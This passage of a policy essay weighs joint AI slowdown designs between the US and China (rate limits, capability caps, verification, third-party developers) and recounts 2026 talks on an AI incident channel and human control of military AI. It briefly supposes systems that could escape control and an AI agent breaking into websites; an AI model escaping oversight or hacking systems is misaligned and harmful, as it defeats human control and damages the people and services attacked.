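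A government considering a pause would have to judge how long its lead was. Estimates of the US lead over China in 2026 range from about four to eight months on broad tests. A government that believed it was eight months ahead and paused for six would expect to keep a two-month lead, but if its real lead was four months, it would end up two months behind. A single company has even less time. If its closest American competitor is a month behind, it loses its lead after a month's pause, even though the US is still well ahead of China.

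### Slowing together

A joint slowdown avoids this problem, but its effect on the gap depends on how the two sides design it. Suppose again that the leader is at 100 and the follower at 50, and both double every four months. If an agreement halves their growth rates, both double every eight months and the ratio stays at two to one. The follower still reaches 100 when the leader reaches 200, but this takes eight months instead of four.

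A rate limit slows the contest without changing its course, so it may not preserve the lead. If a leader at 100 doubles every four months and a follower at 50 doubles every three, the follower catches up after a year, when both reach 800. If both growth rates are halved, the follower still catches up at 800, but after two years.

Under a cap, both sides stop at a fixed level. With a cap of 120, the leader has to stop after about one month and the follower after about five, and they end up equal. A higher cap only delays this. With a cap of 800, the leader would stop after 12 months and the follower after 16.

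So the leader has reason to prefer a rate limit, which the follower could see as a promise to stay behind, especially if it expects to catch up soon. The follower has reason to prefer a cap, which the leader could see as a demand to give away its advantage. Brezhnev took the follower's side in a similar argument when he insisted on equal limits for multiple-warhead missiles.

Negotiators could instead set unequal caps. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleship fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty stopped an expensive competition, but many Japanese officers resented the lower limit, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. In the AI example, caps of 200 and 100 would keep the ratio at two to one, and the follower would have the same reason to resent its lower cap.

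The two sides' interests can move closer together when both see danger in more powerful systems. If both believed that any system above 120 was likely to escape control, the leader would lose little of value by stopping there. But a cap at 120 would take away the leader's advantage for no obvious benefit if they thought the danger began only at 10,000.

**Verification.** The leader can tolerate slower detection of cheating under a rate limit than under a cap, because its lead protects it. If the follower secretly returned to full speed while the leader kept to the halved rate, the follower would need eight months to catch up. Under a cap, once both sides were at 120, a cheat would be ahead immediately and have 2.8 times its rival's capability after six months. The follower has no lead to protect it. If the leader cheated on a rate limit for six months, its capability would rise from 2 to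 about 3.4 times the follower's, so the follower has more reason to demand strict inspections.

Inspectors would also have to measure capability. Published comparisons have put the US–China gap at 2 to 28 percent, and the two governments could argue indefinitely about which index to use. Inspectors could more easily count chips and measure electricity, but capability would keep rising under a fixed limit on computing power as algorithms improved. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so the same chips can do what three times as many could do a year earlier. At that rate, inspectors would have to cut the permitted computing power by about two-thirds every year to keep capability at 120. An equal limit would also remove the leader's advantage in chips, which is the United States' largest advantage.

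An agreement between two countries doesn't bind a third. Suppose another developer is at 40 and keeps doubling every four months. It would overtake the leader after about 11 months under the rate limit, and pass both sides after a little more than six months under the cap. In practice it would probably slow down, because it could no longer copy new methods from the leaders. The United States and China had most of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so together they could hold back most newcomers. But they would have to agree to restrict chip sales to everyone else and to stop publishing models that newcomers could build on.

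### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The two governments have not begun to negotiate a slowdown of either kind. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. That would protect both countries without requiring either to concede anything to the other.

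Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the two leaders met in Washington in September and agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

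Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on renting chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself.

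That understanding is still vague. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the meeting. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they have yet to decide what counts as a major military action. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

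By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the round of talks due in November had taken place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before the planned AI incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

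Such a channel hardly changes the balance of power, so it should be easier to agree on than a limit on development. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit. He says cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. The two governments also disagree about who else should take part. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).
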